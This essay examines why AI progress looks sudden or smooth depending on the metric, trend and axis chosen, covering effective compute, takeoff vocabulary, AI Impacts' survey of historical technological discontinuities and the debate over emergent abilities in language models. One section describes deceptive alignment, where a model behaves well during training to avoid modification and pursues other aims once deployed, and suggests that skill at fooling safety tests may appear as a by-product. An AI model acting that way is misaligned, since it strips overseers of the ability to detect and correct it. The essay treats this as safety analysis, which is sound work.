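# Why AI progress looks sudden on some measures and smooth on others

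## What it means to say that AI progress jumped

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since about 2010, but researchers disagree about whether they improved steadily or in jumps separated by long periods of little change. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance well above the earlier trend in the same quantity. The disagreement matters for safety because steady progress gives developers and governments some hope of finding a problem in a weak system before anyone builds a strong one, and a large enough jump would remove that hope.

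Much of the disagreement, though, is about graphs. Two analysts can plot the same models, release dates and test results, and one may get a straight line while the other gets a sudden jump, even if neither has made a mistake.

### Metric, axis and trend

To call an advance discontinuous, an analyst has to choose a metric, an axis and a trend. The metric is the measure of progress, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. The axis is what the analyst plots the metric against, usually calendar time or the amount of computation used to train the model. The trend is the stretch of past data that the analyst extends forward to predict the new point.

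The same AI progress can look gradual or sudden depending on the metric. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part starts tiny but grows faster than the rest. A graph of AI technology then rises gradually, while a graph of world output shows almost no effect from AI until AI is close to transforming the economy, and then surges.

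The choice of trend is easier to overlook. Another post, *Continuous takeoff is a bad name*, points out that continuity in the mathematical sense settles very little. An S-shaped curve is continuous but notoriously hard to extrapolate from its lower half, while a staircase is discontinuous but easy to predict after a few steps. The post argues that people really want to know how closely future progress will resemble past progress, and that depends on which past they have in mind. Some metrics have no earlier trend to compare with. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, excludes the moment when a metric first rises from zero. Every metric that starts at zero has such a moment, whereas breaks in curves that were already rising seem to be rare.

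### Compute and effective compute

On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, while on a logarithmic scale they represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Each tenfold step is an order of magnitude. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year makes a curve that gets steeper each year on an ordinary scale, but a straight line on a logarithmic one.

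AI researchers use logarithmic scales mostly for training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same fivefold rate and estimates that, if it continued until 2030, the largest models could be trained on roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. That increase would be about three and a half tenfold steps on a logarithmic axis.

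AI progress depends on better algorithms as well as chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method matches last year's performance with a third of the calculations, a model trained with that method and last year's full compute has three times the effective compute of last year's model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows more than tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, higher spending on hardware and better algorithms to get a conservative estimate of about tenfold a year.

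These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, and finds that efficiency improves several times over each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows between 15-fold and 300-fold, or between 1.2 and 2.5 steps on the logarithmic axis. Two analysts who agree about the chips and the test scores could therefore disagree about how far apart the same year's models are on that axis, with one placing them twice as far apart as the other does.

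Growth in effective compute also depends on which improvements are counted. Developers improve models after pre-training, for example by teaching them to use tools or to reason at greater length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold, or five to six tenfold steps, between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, which came about four years later. Counting the improvements made after pre-training brings the figure closer to ten million-fold, or seven steps.

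The measured size of an algorithmic improvement can depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an old training method with a new one through a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 3, the new method needs a third as much compute. A method might be worth a factor of 2 in a small training run and a factor of 10 in a huge one (invented numbers), so any single multiplier would hold only at one reference amount of compute. As training runs get bigger, such a method will seem to improve from year to year although nobody has changed it.

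The definition can also lead to circular reasoning, because it measures the gain from an algorithm by matching performance. If an analyst matches models on one score and then plots that score against effective compute, the matching itself will place the models on a line. A straight line is evidence of regularity only if the efficiency estimates do not come from that score.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "effective compute" to mean the research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply by running finished models. That is a different quantity, and its growth rate is not interchangeable with the ones above.

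### One invented model, several verdicts

Take an imaginary score that rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute:

S = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is the effective compute of today's best model, which scores 50. Effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, about the pace in *From AGI to ASI*, so the score rises 10 points a year.

Then one developer makes the tenfold increase in two months, and its new model scores 60. On a graph against the logarithm of effective compute, the model falls exactly on the trend line, because ten times the compute added ten points. On a calendar graph, the old trend would have reached 60 in month 12, so the model, which arrived in month 2, is 10 months ahead of trend.

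A second analyst might prefer a longer record, over which the score rose only 5 points a year on average, and extend that pace from today's 50. A 10-point gain would then take 24 months, so the same model is 22 months ahead of this trend.

The original trend can also be plotted against raw training compute. In this example, a normal year's tenfold increase comes from five times the compute and twice the algorithmic efficiency, while the two-month burst came from twice the compute and five times the efficiency. The original trend is then 10 points per fivefold increase in raw compute, so a doubling should add 4.3 points. The model gained 10, which puts it 5.7 points above the trend. The same test result has now been on trend, above trend, and ahead of schedule by two different amounts of calendar time.

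The growth rate after the burst also matters. If effective compute goes back to growing tenfold a year, the burst was a level jump, meaning a one-off rise after which progress continues at the old rate. The new calendar curve then stays 10 months ahead of the old one.

A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. If effective compute grows 100-fold a year from today, with no burst, the score rises 20 points a year and the calendar slope doubles. The line against effective compute stays the same, because each tenfold increase still adds 10 points. No single month shows a jump, but the lead over the old trend grows by a month every month.

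The table compares the cases twelve months from today. Its last row adds a gain that effective compute does not explain, such as a trick that improves only this score.

| Case | Growth in effective compute | Score at month 12 | Against log effective compute | Against the old calendar trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 10-fold | 60 | On the line | On trend |
| Tenfold in two months, then normal pace | 68-fold | 68.3 | On the line | 10 months ahead, a constant lead |
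| 100-fold a year | 100-fold | 70 | On the line | 12 months ahead, and the lead is growing |
| One-off gain of 10 points, then normal pace | 10-fold | 70 | 10 points above | 12 months ahead, a constant lead |

The bottom two rows have the same score on the same date. That score alone isn't enough to tell a lasting acceleration, which implies a score of 90 a year later, from a lucky trick, which implies 80.

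A slope can also be steep without any break. If effective compute had always grown 100-fold a year, then 20 points a year would be the trend and no model would be ahead of it, but keeping up would still be hard. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous in that points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but is still too steep to ski down safely.

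### How “slow” came to mean “smooth”

The field's own vocabulary blurs the difference between the shape of progress and its speed. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classified takeoffs by duration: a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

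In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) used the same words for something closer to the shape of progress. He defined a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow takeoff as a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. He argued that a slow takeoff was more likely because it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first, and those would already transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, became the best-known defender of the opposite view, which leaves more room for big insights that nobody sees coming.

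By a common test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* quotes this test and then criticises it. At 3% growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so in the “slow” scenario the economy grows about six times faster than people are used to.

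In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, proposes replacing “slow” and “fast” with “smooth” and “sharp”, or else “soft” and “hard”. For a long time, he thought a “slow takeoff” was one that took more calendar time. But he weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be quicker on average, because AI helps build its successors throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff developers don't seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. He worries that policymakers who hear “slow” will conclude that they have plenty of time.

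Arnold is right about the word, but his argument is mainly about when powerful AI arrives, which is separate from how long the dangerous stretch lasts. The invented score can show the difference. Suppose serious danger begins 40 points above today. On a smooth path, AI speeds up research from the start, and the score rises by 10, 14 and 16 points in successive years. It reaches the danger level after three years, and the last 5 points take nearly four months. On a sharp path, the score rises by 10 points a year for three and a half years, then gains the last 5 points in a week. The smooth path reaches the danger level about six months sooner but takes far longer to cover the last 5 points, so calling it “slow” or “fast” describes only one of these facts.

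### Why the calendar matters for deceptive alignment

The final stretch matters most if a model might hide its aims. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this possibility deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves its other aims for now. In the paper's toy example, the designers want a robot on a small grid to go to corner A, but it has learned to want corner B. It gets two rounds of training, in which going to B would lead the training process to modify it, and then three rounds of deployment without modification. If the robot understands this and cares about all five rounds, its best plan is to go to A in both training rounds, just as a robot that wanted A would, and then to B in all three deployment rounds.

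Good test results are therefore weak evidence about a capable model of this kind, and overseers (the developers, outside evaluators and governments who could detect a dangerous model and act on it) may have to learn from weaker models that try to deceive and do it badly. Once they catch such an attempt, they need calendar time to investigate, attempt a fix and perhaps halt a project. Suppose the first clumsy deception appears at 60 on the invented score, and a model that scores 80 could do serious harm while hiding its aims. The gap between the two scores is always two tenfold increases in effective compute, but the time overseers have before models reach 80 depends on the pace of growth. They have two years at the normal pace, one year at 100-fold a year, and four months if developers keep up the pace of the two-month burst.

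## Measuring a jump in years: the AI Impacts survey of past technologies

AI Impacts spent about five years studying how often technologies have jumped ahead of trend. Its researchers gathered records for ships, bridges, explosives, books, chess programs and more, and measured every jump by how many years ahead of trend it was. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, offers the result as a baseline for how likely AI is to jump. Evidence about AI itself can then raise or lower that estimate.

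### How the survey measures a jump

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for steep-looking graphs. For each technology, they looked for metrics with historical data. A technology can usually be measured in many ways. For example, a better cotton gin, the machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, might raise the amount one worker can gin in a day, lower the cost of ginned cotton, or injure fewer people. The researchers left out metrics that jump for uninteresting reasons, such as how much seltzer one shop delivers to one street.

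Next they decided what the trend had been just before each data point by choosing a starting date and a shape, either linear (the same amount added every year) or exponential (the same percentage added every year). When the data were ambiguous they favoured exponential, and they rarely tried any other curve. If progress sped up, they still judged the first fast point against the old trend, but after two fast points in a row they generally started a new trend. The past rate is the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the chosen stretch.

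For a linear trend, the size of the jump is then:

years ahead = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a metric had been rising by 2 units a year. It stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a metric that stands still for a century and then rises exactly to its old trend line has a discontinuity of zero years.

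A lead of at least ten years makes a discontinuity "substantial", and a lead of at least a hundred makes it "large". Finally, a researcher labels the discontinuity "robust" if they judge that the point clearly breaks with an established trend. Rouen Cathedral shows why this label is needed. In 1876 it became the tallest existing freestanding structure, at 151 metres against 147 for the previous holder. The maximum height had risen by an average of about a centimetre a year over a record that begins in prehistory, so the extra four metres put the cathedral some 300 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts lists this as a large discontinuity but not a robust one.

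### One ship, 416 years ahead or 11

The choice between a linear and an exponential trend can affect the result more than any other part of the calculation. Suppose a metric rises from 100 to 200 in ten years, then to 800 in the next ten. On a linear trend, the past rate is 10 units a year, so the last gain of 600 units equals 60 years of progress at that rate. It took only 10 years, so the final point is 50 years ahead of the trend.

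If the trend is exponential, the metric had been doubling every ten years. Going from 200 to 800 takes two doublings, or 20 years of progress, and the point is only 10 years ahead of the trend. Depending on the trend assumed, the jump is either five times the threshold for a substantial discontinuity or just at it, and the first two data points are not enough to determine which trend is right.

The jump disappears on a third curve, a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. On this curve, one divided by the metric falls in a straight line. It falls from 0.01 to 0.005 in the first ten years, so it should reach zero ten years later. The metric should therefore reach 800 seven and a half years after the first ten, and the actual point comes two and a half years later than that.

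The SS Great Eastern, a British passenger ship of 1858, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest battleships because the researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships. If the battleships had been growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of their trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

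But the battleships had been growing faster than an exponential. One divided by the cube of their tonnage falls in a roughly straight line, which reaches zero in about 1869. In 1858, this trend implied ships of unlimited size within eleven years, so no ship of that year could be more than eleven years ahead of it. AI Impacts therefore gives the Great Eastern a lead of 11 years in tonnage on this trend.

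Neither curve predicted ship sizes well. Ships of unlimited size never came, and catching up with the Great Eastern took far less than four centuries. One ship exceeded its length in 1899, and another exceeded its gross tonnage in 1901. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere, who investigated the ship independently, puts its lead at about 40 years by length, which is close to the time rivals took. Even that may overstate its lead, since the ship lost money and gave others little reason to copy it. The "years" in the measure describe the old trend and give little indication of how long a lead will last.

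### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends (it has also given the number as 37) in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. There were 88 such discontinuities in all, but only 20 were robust. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century on at least one metric.

| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
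|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
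| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

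The data in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* are rough, but lead author Katja Grace writes that she would be surprised if further checking added or removed more than three events. The list also depends on which metrics the researchers happened to pick. Four of the ten events come from three closely related trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any given year, but AI Impacts also calculates that these jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The second figure is more than a hundred times larger because a jump produces so much progress in so little time. The yearly chance is relevant to whether AI will jump next year, while the share of progress is relevant to whether AI will pass a particular dangerous level in the middle of a jump.

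The survey also found that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and 5.7 degrees a year after it. AI Impacts calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is confirmed, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

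The measure can also miss a change in slope. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164 miles per hour a year. Yet AI Impacts finds no discontinuity of ten years against a single linear trend through all the records, because no record was far enough above it.

### Planes and bombs

The 1919 flight shows how the formula works. Ocean liners had raised the record average speed across the Atlantic from about 11 knots in 1841 to about 26 in 1909, or by 0.22 knots a year. John Alcock and Arthur Brown then flew across in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots. At the liners' rate of improvement, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. Ten years had passed since the last record, so the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend.

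Aircraft themselves made no such leap in 1919. AI Impacts also charted airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 and found only one jump of more than ten years, in 1956. Planes had been getting faster all along, but until 1919 none could fly far enough to cross the ocean, so their speed did not count toward the transatlantic record. When their range passed about 1,600 miles, the record reflected years of gradual improvement all at once. AI Impacts notes a similar pattern with intercontinental missiles.

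Someone could have predicted the 1919 jump in the transatlantic record by following the speed and range of planes, but not by following the record alone. The same might be true of AI. If doing something dangerous requires several skills at once, a model might improve steadily at each skill but become dangerous suddenly, when the last one is good enough.

With nuclear weapons, two metrics of the same technology disagree even more sharply. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* first looks at explosive power per kilogram, compared with TNT. Over about 1,100 years, the best explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to nearly twice its power, a growth rate of about 0.1% a year. "Fat Man", the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for its weight. That is a 2,400-fold leap, which would have taken almost 7,000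 years at the old percentage rate. (On a linear trend through the same data it would have taken 3.8 million years.)

The cost of an explosion shows no clear progress. The comparison below gives the cost, in 2014 dollars, of releasing as much energy as a ton of TNT.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
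| Early atomic bomb, average including development | $111,000 |

These figures are shaky because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, which makes conventional weapons look cheaper than they were. AI Impacts also lacks a long price record, so it can't calculate how many years of earlier progress a jump would equal. Still, it is unclear that the first atomic bombs were any cheaper per unit of energy than earlier weapons.

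Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that this is because people search hardest for improvements in the things they care about most, so those metrics rise smoothly if there are plenty of small improvements to find. Armies cared more about cost than about weight. She also considers the explanation that people take up each project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, so nothing suddenly becomes a bargain, but she rejects it here. A few years before the bomb, even most physicists thought it impossible, so nobody had weighed up the project and turned it down.

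Governments ultimately cared about the full cost of an attack rather than energy per dollar. A nuclear attack needed one plane, whereas the same destruction with ordinary bombs needed a fleet of planes and their crews. Grace therefore thinks that the full cost may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

### The chess jump of 2007

Only two of the survey's trends concern AI, and neither contains a ten-year jump. One is image recognition. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the deep learning boom, was at most a few years ahead of the trend, but the trend covered only two years.

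The other is chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two ratings corresponds to a given chance of winning. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that the top program's rating rose by a fairly steady 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. The rating then jumped. AI Impacts at first dated the jump to 2007 and described it as a bit over five years of progress. Its later *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the jump to 2008 and calls it a four-year discontinuity. The two figures may well agree, since making five years of progress in one year puts the rating four years ahead of the trend.

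Part of the leap came from the association's move to faster computers in 2008, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, or more than two years of normal progress. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Grace found that two other rating lists also jumped, although neither had changed its hardware, so the new program explains some of the leap. She saw no further progress between 2008 and 2013, by which time the old trend would have reached roughly the same rating.

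### Objections to the survey

AI Impacts looked for jumps, so its sample can't be typical. About a third of its trends contain a large robust discontinuity, and AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound on how common these discontinuities are among trends in general.

Sempere tried to avoid the problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and read about each. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list. If a stricter investigation confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, would have a large robust jump.

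Sempere's sample is better, but the measurement is looser because it rests mostly on one person's reading of Wikipedia. A commenter who compared the two projects found eight technologies in both. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps and the eighth as a maybe, while AI Impacts had confirmed three. Together, the two projects suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. Both estimate the chance that a technology will jump at some point in its history, and the chance that it will jump just as it becomes dangerous must be lower.

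Some of the jumps also came from sudden spending. The United States spent heavily on the atomic bomb almost as soon as it knew that one was feasible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that this was possible because nuclear weapons were already worth building when scientists discovered them. Companies, by contrast, have known for years that AI is valuable and have raised their spending on it step by step.

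One commenter on Sempere's post takes this as a reason to expect smoother progress in AI. Another thought that a forecasting report by researcher Ajeya Cotra had mostly assumed that spending would not jump, and did not recall it examining whether any major actor might be secretly running a Manhattan Project for AI. The first commenter replied that a large jump in spending seemed infeasible. AI projects at the time cost about $100 million, while an American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion. Even that ten-thousandfold increase would have put a project slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power for AI. Spending is easier to monitor than ideas, but overseers would have equally little time to respond to a jump caused by either.

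The third objection concerns metrics that nobody was trying to improve. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as measuring "product features", such as the size of ships, which are desirable but not the main point of the product. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The Paris Gun is an extreme case. The German army built it to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, and its altitude record was a by-product.

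AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its hypothetical example, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second, so manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more. On this view, the jumps in the survey are mostly in things that matter less, and AI's overall usefulness should rise more smoothly than its individual abilities.

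A commenter on Sempere's post replies that any strategically significant ability matters, whether or not developers set out to improve it. This seems right, and it applies especially to deceptive alignment. Developers want models that write good code and answer questions well, not models that can fool a safety test, so the ability to fool one would arise as a by-product, much like the Paris Gun's altitude. Smooth progress on the metrics developers care about is therefore weak evidence that other abilities will improve smoothly too.

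A broader complaint in the same discussion is that almost anything looks continuous if a historian finds enough old data. A few specialists may have watched a number climb for years, but that didn't help everyone else. The commenter would rather ask whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it, and wonders whether progress in large ships felt continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replies that he did not use earlier progress to explain away sudden changes like this. He counted radar as a discontinuity because it progressed so fast, even though engineers improved it through several versions during the Second World War, and he points out that it affected German decisions. The complaint applies more strongly to the AI Impacts measure, which compares a new point with the old trend and leaves out how quickly anyone could respond.

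### Ten years in a fast-moving field

The ten-year threshold requires a larger jump in a fast field than in a slow one. If a quantity doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. A thousandfold jump is only about ten doublings, which at the old rate would have taken about 3.3 years, so it would not count as a substantial discontinuity even if it happened overnight.

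The table shows how the same leap fares against different prior trends, assuming that it takes no time at all.

| Doubling time of the old trend | Lead from a tenfold leap | Lead from a thousandfold leap | Leap needed for a ten-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 332 years | 997 years | 7% |
| 10 years | 33 years | 100 years | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | Just under 10 years | About 1,000-fold |
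| 4 months | 1.1 years | 3.3 years | About a billionfold |

Nuclear weapons would also have failed the test if explosives had been doubling in power every four months before 1945, because the 2,400-fold leap to the atomic bomb would then have equaled less than four years of progress. Training compute for frontier language models grows almost that fast, about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. To be ten years ahead of that trend, a developer would have to use about ten million times as much compute as the trend predicts.

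The survey's "robust" label excludes small gains that look huge against a slow trend, like Rouen Cathedral's four metres, but none of its rules restores a huge gain that looks small against a fast trend. The rule for starting a new trend makes such gains even easier to miss. After two fast points in a row, the researchers generally adopt the faster rate, so later leaps must be larger to count as discontinuities. AI could therefore have had no ten-year discontinuities and still have made leaps that would count as enormous in any other field.

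Measuring a jump in years is meant to pick out surprises. If a quantity has been doubling every four months for years, people should already expect a thousandfold gain within 3.3 years, and a model that reaches it early is less of a shock than the atomic bomb was. But people can expect a gain without being ready for it, because those who test models, fix them and write the rules don't work faster when the trend is steeper.

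The formula still works for AI. It puts Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, ahead of trend on one index and near it on another. But the threshold needs to change, and should depend on how long overseers take to respond. If outside evaluators need six months to test a new kind of model and the developer needs another six to fix what they find, a one-year jump would use up all of that time.

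## Sudden abilities in language models: GPT-3's arithmetic and the choice of score

The technologies in the AI Impacts survey surprised people by arriving early, but language models can also surprise people by improving abruptly as they grow. Developers often train a family of models that share a design and differ mainly in size, and on some tests the small models fail almost completely while the largest does well. Researchers plot these results against training compute or the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. A jump on such a graph means that an ability appears suddenly as models grow, regardless of how long that growth took.

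The standard example of a sudden ability comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 models of 2020. On three-digit addition, a model with about 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025).

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above chance. One of the paper's examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

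Another example shows how flat scores can mislead experts. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance without such a redesign. Dangerous abilities could also appear this way, and tests of smaller models would give no warning.

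### From single tokens to whole answers

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives one point for a perfect answer and nothing for any other, so the model's average score is p¹⁰. The model gets about 0.1% of answers right if p is 0.5, 35% if p is 0.9 and 90% if p is 0.99.

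A model can therefore make most of its progress on single tokens before its exact-match score rises much. Raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.51 adds about 0.02 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about nine.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed this as an explanation for many of the reported jumps. They started from the finding that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. For a single token, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a loss of zero means that the model was certain and right. If N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, their model for an answer of T tokens is:

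loss per token = (N / c)^α

p = e^(−loss)

exact match ≈ p^T

wrong tokens per answer ≈ T × (1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to an invented family of models in which the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Relative model size | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens in a ten-token answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 2.9 | 3% |
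| 100 | 84% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.8 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.4 | 65% |

The last column rises slowly and then quickly, without a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues name two further conditions that can make the rise look sudden. The first is a test with too few questions. On a 100-question test, the smallest model in the table would score exactly zero about nine times in ten, which looks like a complete lack of the ability. The second is a shortage of large models. If a developer had trained only the first, second and last models in the table, the graph would show 0%, 3% and 65%.

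The GPT-3 series has a gap like this between its two largest models. Wei and colleagues list the 13-billion-parameter model as using about twice as much training compute as the 6.7-billion one, and the 175-billion model as using almost 14 times as much as the 13-billion one. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an increase that large takes about 19 months. The graph cannot show whether accuracy rose steadily between those two models or jumped at some point.

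As a rough check, we can assume the model gets each digit of a three-digit sum right independently. The chance of getting one digit right is then the cube root of the accuracy.

| Parameters | Training compute (calculations) | Sums right | Implied chance that a digit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80% | 93% |

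Accuracy on whole sums rose by about 25 points per tenfold increase in compute between the first two models, and by about 64 points between the last two, where the famous jump occurred. Over the same intervals, improvement in the implied accuracy on single digits slowed from about 76 points per tenfold increase to about 44.

This calculation assumes that errors in different digits are independent, which is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say of their own model. A mistake in carrying a one, for example, can make the next digit wrong too. Many of the sums also have four digits. Still, the calculation shows that scores of 1%, 8% and 80% are compatible with quite ordinary underlying progress.

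### Scoring the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers, after showing it two worked examples. They then scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer.

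GPT-3's arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly when answers were scored by exact match and the correct answer was four or five digits long. When the same answers were scored by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size, so only the scoring can account for the difference.

They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got some sums exactly right, at a rate above chance. It had scored zero earlier because the test was too small to detect a low success rate. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula p^T predicts.

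Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from researchers at many institutions. At most five of its 39 preferred scores showed any sign of emergence. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand.

Multiple-choice grade gives a model one point if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and zero otherwise. Unlike exact match, it doesn't require the model to get a chain of tokens right. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from zero points to one. The Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, barely changes. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped on multiple-choice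 grade, the jumps disappeared.

The BIG-Bench figures are weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment. If most tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grade, most jumps will appear on those scores whatever causes them. The count of five also depends on how emergence is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the whole range of a family's results by the typical step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer's team counted a case as emergent only if this ratio exceeded 100, which Berti and colleagues consider too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The hand-labelled list avoids this problem and gives a similar result, with emergence on four of the 39 scores.

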